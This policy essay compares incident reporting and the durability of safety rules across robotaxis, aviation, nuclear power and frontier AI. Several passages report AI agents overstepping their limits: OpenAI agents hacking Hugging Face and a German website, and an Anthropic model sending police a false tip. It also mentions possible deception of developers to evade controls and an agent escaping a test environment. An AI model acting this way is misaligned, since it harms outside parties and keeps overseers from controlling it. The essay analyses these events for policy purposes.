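**Accountability.** A court can fine, disqualify or imprison a careless driver, but not a car. Philosophers worry that nobody can fairly answer for what a machine does, a problem that Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. For robotaxis, a company wrote the software and decided to use it, so the gap is mostly a practical question of whether the company faces serious enough consequences. Koopman doubts that insurance is much of a deterrent, since a profitable company can pay higher premiums, and a settlement can end a case without an admission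 of fault. But a company can also lose its permits, as Cruise did, which costs far more than most drivers would ever pay. Clear rules on who is liable would address weak accountability more directly than a stricter safety standard, and would work at any level of safety.

### Mistakes and values in public judgment

Breyer and Sunstein treat much of the public's fear as error, but Slovic wrote in a 1987 article that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes to risk. Lay people care more than experts do about whether a risk is voluntary, fair or potentially catastrophic, and these concerns can be legitimate. Choosing to count only deaths is also a value judgment, so experts can't claim their definition of risk is neutral.

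The legal scholar Dan Kahan went further in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a critique of Sunstein written with Slovic and two other colleagues. It argues that people's beliefs about risk tend to follow their view of how society should work. For example, people with egalitarian and communitarian values worry more about nuclear power and pollution than people who favour hierarchy and individual freedom. If so, people who fear a technology may partly be objecting to the kind of society it represents, and an expert panel that dismisses their fear as a mistake is taking sides in a political argument.

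Sunstein answered that values cannot make a false belief true. Someone who thinks that robotaxis injure more pedestrians than human drivers do is wrong about the record so far, whatever they think of technology companies. Many people also take their beliefs about risk from those around them because they have little information of their own. Relying on others in this way is an ordinary source of error and deserves no special respect.

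Both sides are partly right about robotaxis. The bar owner at the rally for KitKat complained that nobody had asked residents for their consent, a political claim that no crash rate could refute. But some objections are factual, and if someone refuses to ride because they believe the cars crash constantly, the crash rates show that they are wrong. Kahan's theory also predicts that people will accept or reject the crash rates according to their values, so better data could fail to change the minds even of people whose stated reasons are entirely factual.

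### Which reasons better data would remove

| Reason for a stricter standard | What better data could settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Too few miles to measure deaths | Almost all of it, after a billion miles or more | Doubt about software newer than the record |
| Uncertain human benchmark | Most of it, if researchers knew who drives where, when and in what condition | Which human driver is the right comparison |
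| Distrust of company figures | Much of it, if every company had to report its mileage and outsiders could check crashes | Distrust of companies for other reasons |
| A fault that the whole fleet shares | How often updates have caused harm | The chance of a rare failure in many cars at once |
| Risk shifted onto other people | Who is hurt, and how often | Whether a lower total can justify a loss for one group |
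| Negligent driving | How often it happens | Whether a good average excuses it |
| Lack of consent or accountability | Very little | Who should decide, and who should answer for harm |

The first three reasons justify caution that should shrink as the evidence grows. An extra margin of safety makes sense when the benchmark is poor, and Koopman and Widen note that a margin of ten times or more would make many of the finer adjustments unnecessary. Someone who asks for five times the safety because the figures might be wrong should be willing to ask for less once outsiders have confirmed them. Waymo's record already resolves much of this concern for injuries but not for deaths, and it provides no evidence about companies that keep their mileage secret.

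The other reasons do not lead to any particular multiple. A rule that a machine must be five times as safe would exclude a careful car that was three times as safe, and would admit one that was six times as safe but regularly drove past stopped school buses. A regulator worried about negligence can prohibit the negligent behaviour, and one worried about a shared fault can require companies to introduce updates in a few cars first. Both measures are stricter than anything that applies to an ordinary driver, but neither depends on misjudging how often the cars crash.

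## What public reaction does to incident disclosure

A regulator can't order a software repair until it learns that something went wrong, and the company that runs the machine often knows before the regulator does. Cruise's reports to regulators left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Almost three months passed before OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian government and the Philadelphia police what their models had done. A company that expects a backlash has more to lose by disclosing an incident, so public reaction may affect how much officials find out.

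### When hiding an incident pays

Suppose that a company cares only about money. Disclosing an incident will cost it D, which includes compensation, penalties and lost customers. If it hides the incident, there is a chance q that somebody else will reveal it, and the company will then lose a larger amount, C. Hiding is cheaper on average when

q × C < D

In a hypothetical example, an incident does harm that would justify a cost of $5 million, but the company expects public anger to raise the cost of disclosure to $20 million. If the company hides the incident, it has a 10% chance of being discovered, which would cost it $100 million. Hiding therefore has an expected cost of $10 million and saves the company $10 million on average. If the reaction had matched the harm, disclosure would have cost $5 million and been the cheaper choice.

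Even with the larger reaction, the company would do better to disclose if the chance of discovery were above 20%, or if discovery cost more than $200 million. Public anger at incidents gives companies a reason to hide them, which anger at concealment counteracts. If the public became twice as harsh about both, the break-even chance would still be 20%.

The chance of discovery depends on the kind of incident. A robotaxi crash usually leaves a victim, witnesses and a police report. California, for example, learned about the dragging from another agency. An AI agent that gets into a website may leave only log entries that nobody reads. Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. Companies are therefore probably more tempted to hide agent incidents.

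The attack on Hugging Face was different because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, 2026, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI's announcement is therefore weak evidence that companies will voluntarily disclose incidents nobody else has noticed.

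### Whether disclosure softens the reaction

Crisis researchers use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing bad news about oneself before anyone else does. In an experiment published as *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen had participants read about a company in a crisis. They found the company more credible when it had revealed the problem itself than when another party had. Participants who found the company more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe.

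This suggests that D is smaller than C, but it does not show that a company is better off disclosing a problem than hiding it. The experiment compared two ways for the public to learn of a problem, but a company tempted to hide one hopes the public never will.

In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors, apologising, and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), by Allen Kachalia and colleagues, found that after the program began, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75.

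Disclosure at least did not cause the surge in lawsuits that hospitals often fear. But malpractice claims may have been declining across Michigan anyway, and the study can't separate the effect of disclosing errors from the effect of offering money. And a hospital discloses an error privately to one patient, while an AI company's disclosure can become national news within a day.

### Confidential reports in aviation

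American aviation has tried to make it less risky for people to disclose their mistakes. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and anyone else can report a hazard or an error to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started the programme in 1975. It soon handed the reports to NASA, because people would be more willing to report mistakes to an agency that could not punish them. The FAA still pays for most of the work, while NASA funds the director to protect the system's independence, according to NASA (2017).

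FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what happens to a report:

1. The reporter fills out a form that includes a strip with their name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the responsible agencies with the name attached.
3. For any other report, NASA can contact the reporter for more information. It then stamps the strip, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
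4. NASA deletes details that could identify anyone in the report. It promptly sends urgent warnings to the FAA and others who need them.
5. NASA publishes findings from the reports. Its monthly bulletin, *Callback*, uses anonymised examples to teach lessons, as the pilots' association AOPA notes.

The FAA promises not to use these reports as evidence against anyone, except for crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation in some other way, such as from a radar record, it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence as long as the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence. The reporter must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent the report within 10 days. The FAA may still record that a violation occurred.

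The system had received a million reports by March 2012 and was receiving more than 60,000 a year, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2012). Its director said that it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality and credited the reports with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. Many people will report under such terms, but these numbers don't show how many would have reported without them.

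ASRS would not have protected Cruise, because it excludes accidents and its waiver covers only individuals. It is a better model for reporting near misses. An engineer at an AI company could, for example, report that an agent had found a way out of its test environment but had not reached anyone else's computers.

### Public crash reports

By contrast, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and the agency publishes individual crashes with the company's name. The order covers driverless systems and supervised Level 2 systems that were in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

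The agency relaxed the order in 2025. Companies previously had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and had to follow up with an update within 10 days. Since June 16, 2025, they have had five days to report. They also no longer have to report every minor driverless crash. They must report one by the middle of the following month if it probably caused more than $1,000 in property damage. They must also report one that caused less damage if their vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

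NHTSA defends the longer deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. NHTSA estimates that all the changes together reduced yearly paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

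The argument is reasonable for companies that cooperate but weaker for those that don't, because the agency relies partly on companies to call voluntarily about the worst crashes. A one-day deadline would not have fixed the problem with Cruise, which contacted regulators quickly but left out the most important fact.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three details confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written description of the crash. The description is often the most useful to outsiders. The crash-reporting order was due to expire in April 2026, and the agency had planned to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. NHTSA has since requested a three-year extension. Its public data run to May 15, 2026.

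### Laws for frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They have to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury;
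- a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

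The first three categories require actual harm, partly because of a late compromise. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments limited some categories to incidents that do harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the invented example above, a $1 million fine would raise the expected cost of hiding an incident by only $100,000.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met all of the category's conditions. It was unclear whether the agents had tried to deceive OpenAI or had simply used every available means to finish the task. It was harder still to show that a break-in with limited losses demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. At a hearing on August 10, a state emergency official confirmed that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission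 Local reported.

Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, yet the law requires a report only if it was. They would require reports based on what an incident reveals, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure, even if nobody was hurt. The Office of Emergency Services replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is fair, but the law also did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

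New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

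Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, the duty to report depends on how a system is used, not how much computing power went into training it. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or for running critical infrastructure, must report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A biased hiring algorithm could therefore lead to a report in Europe, but not under California's law, even though it might provoke less outrage than a biased manager.

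| System | What calls for a report | Deadline | What the public can see | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Any aviation hazard or error (voluntary) | None, but 10 days to qualify for the waiver | Anonymised findings and examples | 1975 |
| NHTSA order | A crash soon after or during automated driving, if it meets the harm or damage criteria | 5 days if serious, otherwise the 15th of the next month | Individual crashes, with the company's name and some redactions | 2021; current version June 16, 2025 |
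| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No individual reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No individual reports; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The article does not require publication | August 2, 2026 in the original Act; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules |

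The two state laws keep reports from the public but offer companies no waiver like the FAA's. California's emergency office may send a report to other state agencies. New York's office has to consider sending it to the attorney general, so a developer that reports an incident there may be informing an official who can sue it.

California's law raises the chance that an unreported incident will be discovered. It forbids frontier developers from punishing safety staff who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the law. A company deciding whether to report an incident now has to consider that its employees may report it anyway.

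### Why counts mislead

Once reports exist, people count them. The number of reports depends on at least three things:

reports = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

In another invented example, company A's cars drive 50 million miles with two crashes per million miles and record every crash, so the company files 100 reports. Company B's cars drive 10 million miles with five crashes per million miles, but the company learns of only 60% of them, so it files 30. A newspaper could accurately write that A reported more than three times as many crashes as B, although B's cars crashed two and a half times as often per mile.

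NHTSA warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for exposure, because its order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far they drive. It also warns that companies differ in how readily they learn of crashes. Makers of privately owned Level 2 cars may hear of a crash only if the owner tells them, while a robotaxi company may know at once. A company with better recording equipment can therefore look more dangerous. Because of the new damage threshold, a fall in minor crash reports after June 2025 would not by itself show that the cars had improved.

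Another problem is that most entries in AI incident databases come from the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to sort news stories into incidents. One entry, *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat*, lists the harm from KitKat's death as psychological. The AI-generated explanation is that the death of a beloved animal can count as harm to the community, and that the cat was also the shop's property.

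The entry is defensible by that definition. But KitKat's death counted as harm to a community partly because he was famous, and the monitor has no matching list of the animals that human drivers hit. The database therefore can't be used to compare machines with people.

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, including 279 new that year. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, calls it the most comprehensive collection available, but warns that it overrepresents incidents that attract attention or fit current debates. The share of each kind of harm in the database therefore does not show how common that harm is.

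Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for harms to workers. The OECD search returned 600 American incidents from a 19-month period. The AI Incident Database search, which covered its whole collection, yielded 57 after Ledford read the results and removed those that did not fit. Much of the gap comes from definitions, since 35% of the OECD incidents were potential harms that had not yet happened. But a politician could cite either number as the record of AI's harm to workers. Ledford also found that some events, such as the Hollywood strikes, received very heavy coverage regardless of how exposed their industries were to harm from AI.

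Incident counts based on news coverage can also intensify the public reaction they seem to measure. If KitKat's death makes reporters more interested in robotaxis, they will cover smaller incidents, and incident databases will grow even if the cars drive no worse. Anyone who takes that growth as a sign of increasing danger will have more reason to be alarmed.

Exposure for AI agents could be measured in tasks, hours of operation, or tasks in which an agent had internet access, and the right unit is unclear. None of the three American systems for cars and frontier AI requires companies to publish exposure figures, so nobody can tell from incident counts whether one company's agents misbehave more often than another's.

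### Voluntary disclosure in 2026

The law did not require a report on the Hugging Face incident, so the public has depended on what OpenAI chose to release. The details came out in stages. According to Fortune, OpenAI staff revealed at a security conference in August that the agents had worked together through message boards.

OpenAI also let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate, but within limits that Mission Local describes. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and responded. The public therefore learned much more about what the agents did than about whether the company was at fault.

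OpenAI went on to disclose other incidents and had published 19 cases by mid-October. But Reuters connected the company to one it had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could be read as a reason to disclose incidents or a reason to withhold them. The state objected that OpenAI had kept most of its incidents to itself, which suggests that partial disclosure was the problem. But a cautious executive might conclude that admitting to incidents gives prosecutors more to count against the company. The case doesn't show how California would have treated a company that published every incident at once, or one that published none.

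Anthropic's October report included the false tip to the Philadelphia police, who might never have known that a machine had sent it if the company had not called them. Disclosing the incident drew national criticism that Anthropic could probably have avoided by keeping quiet. The company disclosed it even though the inequality favours hiding in such cases.

Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. A company can look worse than its competitors simply because it is more open. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request in August, though it had once opposed the law. The disadvantage of disclosing first may help explain the request, since a rule that applied to every developer would remove some of that disadvantage.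 OpenAI could also have wanted to repair its reputation, or to help shape a law it expected to become stricter anyway.

### Confidential or public reports

Confidentiality makes incidents less damaging to disclose, so it should bring in more reports, especially of near misses that nobody outside would notice. It also protects people from harm that a report could do, for example by describing a weakness that attackers could still use. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public records law because releasing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

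Public reports let outsiders check a company's or agency's conclusions. The insurance institute's researchers needed NHTSA's published descriptions of Waymo crashes to judge which ones warranted a call to the police. If those descriptions had been as secret as California's AI reports, the public would have had to rely much more on Waymo's own analysis. Arnold and Llerena found that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, raised many of the best questions about Hugging Face within days.

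Confidentiality is also harder to maintain in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A yearly summary with enough detail to be useful may therefore reveal which company it describes, and removing that detail to protect the company may make the summary useless. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

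The two approaches can work together if they cover different events. Reports of near misses could go to a body that has no power to punish, on terms like those of ASRS. Reports of harm to outsiders, including a break-in at another organisation, would go to a regulator, and then to the public once the danger had passed. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a full report after staff have dealt with the emergency. With such a notice, Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach within days of OpenAI's discovery, although OpenAI would not have found the breach any sooner.

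## Whether safety rules made after public outrage last

NHTSA began requiring crash reports for automated vehicles in 2021 and relaxed the requirement four years later. Other safety rules have stayed in force for decades after the public alarm that led to them faded. Political scientists have studied how an accident gets a problem onto the political agenda, how public attention then fades, and why only some reforms last after it does.

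### Attention and what remains after it

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful events that affect a particular place or group, and that the public and officials learn about at nearly the same time.

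A focusing event mostly helps people who already wanted a change. Birkland (2018) writes that it gives them the rhetorical devices to argue more effectively. The rally after KitKat's death fits this, since most of the speakers' complaints predated the accident. The Medicare breach fits less well because Australians learned of it only months later, so the focusing event was the prime minister's announcement.

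The economist Anthony Downs described what happens to attention afterwards in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. A problem exists and specialists may know about it, but the public takes little interest.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, in money or in benefits that large groups would have to give up.
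4. Many of them become discouraged or bored, and interest declines.
5. Another issue takes over. The first one gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that began during the excitement continue to work on it.

Downs thought that public alarm creates institutions that outlast it, and that a problem in the last stage of the cycle gets more attention on average than it did before the cycle began.

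*Reforms at Risk*, by Eric Patashnik, examines what happens to reforms after they become law. In 1986 Congress closed many tax loopholes in exchange for lower rates, and later Congresses opened new loopholes. Airline deregulation, which began in 1978, lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares, and new airlines built their businesses on the freedom to set their own. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it breaks up the old network of agencies, committees and interest groups and changes what each group has reason to fight for. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, draws the lesson that reforms last best if they change institutions or the way policy is made.

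Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is an example. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Lyndon Johnson was confident that older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits. The programme has been a great political success, although it did not lead to similar coverage for other groups, which some of its sponsors had hoped for.

*How long do policy changes matter*, a study of American state referendums, offers a different explanation: people stop thinking about an issue once the vote is over. This explanation fitted the data best, and the study found no sign that adopting a policy changes people's opinions or gradually wins it more supporters. If so, fading attention can protect a rule, because repealing it also takes attention. But a company that pays to comply with a safety rule every year is unlikely to forget about it, so the evidence from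 referendums may overstate how safe such rules are from repeal.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, estimated that the two million people nearby received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, less than that of a chest X-ray.

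President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. That October, the commission reported that the most serious health effect had been short-lived mental stress. It blamed people and organisations more than equipment. The operators were poorly trained and worked in a confusing control room, and nobody had warned them about a similar valve failure at an Ohio plant in 1977. The commission also cautioned that a very large and complex set of regulations could itself make plants less safe if companies came to equate following the rules with being safe.

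The NRC nevertheless wrote many new rules. It required better control rooms and operator training, expanded a programme that stationed inspectors permanently at plants, and made a plant's licence depend on an emergency plan for the area within about 10 miles. The utilities created their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, before the end of 1979. It sends teams to examine and grade each plant, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account.

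These institutions still operate, and Patashnik's account explains why better than public fear does. In a 1994 book about the institute, Joseph Rees called the nuclear companies "hostages of each other", because an accident at any plant would threaten them all. Each utility therefore had a reason to want the others inspected, whether or not the public was paying attention. A robotaxi company may have a similar interest in its competitors' safety.

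The emergency-planning rule also gave local governments a stake, but they could use the rule to stop a plant from opening. Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that people could not safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant, and refused to take part in planning. The plant cost more than $5 billion and never went into commercial operation. In 1987 the NRC changed its rule so that it could license a plant without local cooperation, but by 1989 the utility had agreed to close Shoreham.

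Researchers disagree about how much the accident contributed to the decline of reactor construction. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors between 1974 and 1978 and eventually cancelled every one of them. Many were cancelled before the accident, when electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and interest rates were high. Construction costs were also rising steeply for plants finished before 1979. But the new rules forced changes to plants already half built, and delay was very expensive for utilities paying interest on their loans. The accident probably worsened a decline that had already begun, but its effect is hard to isolate because regulation had been tightening throughout the 1970s.

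Political support for nuclear power has since returned. Gallup found that 61% of Americans favoured it in 2025, up from 44% in 2016. In 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a law to speed up reactor licensing. That same year, the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money, announced plans to restart it to supply Microsoft. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

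Three Mile Island is good evidence that safety rules can last for more than 40 years after an accident that did little measurable harm. It doesn't show that they last forever, or that these rules lasted because the public stayed afraid. It also shows why rules can't be judged only by how long they last, because if these rules kept safe nuclear plants from opening, people breathed more pollution from coal plants.

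### Aviation

The United States now investigates air crashes routinely, whether or not they cause public outrage. In 1926, Congress told the Commerce Department to look into the causes of air crashes. The department also ran the airways, so it could end up judging its own work. After a 1935 crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting, Congress set up a separate Air Safety Board in 1938, but President Franklin Roosevelt abolished it in 1940. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes today, dates from 1967 and became fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975.

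The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, whether or not it made the news. It can't fine anyone or write rules, and the law bars anyone from using its conclusions about the cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers, airlines and unions supply technical experts to its investigations, which gives them early access to the facts, and they have less to fear from the conclusions than if the board could punish them. The drawback is that the FAA can decline the board's recommendations, and sometimes does.

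A crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009 led to a more questionable rule. A Colgan Air commuter plane stalled after its captain responded wrongly to a warning, and 50 people died. The victims' families campaigned for stricter standards, and since 2013 most airline co-pilots have needed 1,500 hours of flying experience instead of 250. But both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours. Regional airlines have complained for years that the rule causes a shortage of pilots. The families and the largest pilots' union have defended it, and an attempt in 2023 to let pilots count more simulator time toward the 1,500 hours failed.

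The families and the union are the kind of organised supporters that Patashnik's account predicts. Their success also shows that a rule can survive because people defend it, even if it would not have applied to anyone in the accident that inspired it.

### Automated vehicles

California's rules have become more detailed since the Cruise crash. Since July 2026, a law passed in 2024 has let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The law also requires companies to let emergency officials order their cars out of an area. DMV rules first proposed in 2025 provide for smaller steps than suspension, such as limits on how many cars a company runs or where they drive.

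Cities still lack the power to keep robotaxis out. San Francisco could only ask the state for county votes, and it has since turned to the federal government. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, attributes the renewed scrutiny to traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power cut, the kind of shared failure that Koopman and Widen had warned about.

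Congress may reduce the states' power as well. The SELF DRIVE Act would set national safety standards, allow cars without steering wheels, and override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Waymo's trade group supports the bill and unions oppose it. It advanced in February by 12 to 11 in what Congress Docket, a record of congressional votes, lists as a subcommittee vote, though some early reports described it as a full committee vote. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it. She still expected the parties to agree on a law eventually.

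Michael Brooks (2026), of the Center for Auto Safety, told the subcommittee in January that some of the bills before it were "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would eliminate state and local protections. The industry replies that a car can't change its software at every state border. That is a good argument for national rules on how cars are built, but a weaker one for barring a state from suspending a company whose cars have hurt someone there. If Congress removed that power, states would lose the most consequential tool that officials used after the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco.

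Other bills have attracted much less opposition. In May the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced that it had approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 votes to 1 (*E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). Consumer Reports (2026) welcomed the act's measures on misleading claims about automation and expected Congress to add the act to the transport bill that comes up every five years. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that this transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, contains the first federal framework for driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles.

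Outrage after an incident does not always lead to a new rule. In 2017 the House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote. The Senate's version was still pending when Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg, and it never passed. Her death helped to preserve existing state powers, though perhaps only by strengthening the case of several senators who had already objected to the bill.

In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the Trump administration was responding to more recent incidents by developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. States are also writing rules for driverless trucks amid public wariness and lawsuits, according to Chenoweth's *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026).

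### Frontier AI in 2026

The most detailed proposal for American AI law came from the head of a company that the law would regulate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. In November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to:

- assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
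- submit their models to tests by the government or by organisations that it licenses;
- give outside evaluators inside the company roughly the access that employees have;
- wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.

The government could also block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

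In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) supports most of Amodei's proposal but thinks it falls far short. His group's model predicts that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland wants development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. A law like Amodei's could therefore last for decades and still be too weak to prevent the harm its supporters fear.

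David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term that usually means an agency has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) explain in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks meant large companies want rules they can afford and smaller ones can't. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that in September Sacks had suggested an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which set off much of the new interest in AI laws, was "orchestrated".

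Writers on both the right and the left are suspicious of AI companies' role in writing the rules. The conservative columnist Timothy Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big companies have no need to capture these rules because they wrote them. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, says that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

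The strength of the objection depends on whom a law covers. A mandatory audit costs about the same for a small company as for a large one, so a rule for every AI developer would favour large companies. A rule that applied only to the most expensive models would exempt most small companies. Parts of Amodei's plan are also hard to explain as self-protection. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas, and wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

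Patashnik's work suggests that a rule is more likely to last if powerful companies benefit from it, but that this benefit also makes people suspect the companies of capturing the regulator. Nuclear utilities raised the same problem when they set up their own inspectors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also inspected the plants.

The industry's interests also change. In June, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised restrictions on AI worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Companies may come to defend safety rules if they fear unpredictable officials more.

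Anthropic's record shows how easily a company can drop a voluntary safety promise. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. No regulator had to approve the change, and no outside group could stop it. Nine months later, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised the decision. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by six weeks, but it can reverse that kind of step at any time too.

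The British proposal is at an even earlier stage. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always control AI. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents, but governments have yet to negotiate it.

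| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | Approved by a House subcommittee in February, 12 to 11 |
| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act | Approved by a House committee in May, 48 to 1 |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Approved by a House committee in May; its likely next chair wants to keep working from it |
| Federal rules on how automated vehicles behave | In development since at least July |
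| Amodei's legislation | An outline; Congress has passed no such law |
| Draft AI law that would override state laws for three years | Published in June |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally | Dropped in February and not restored |

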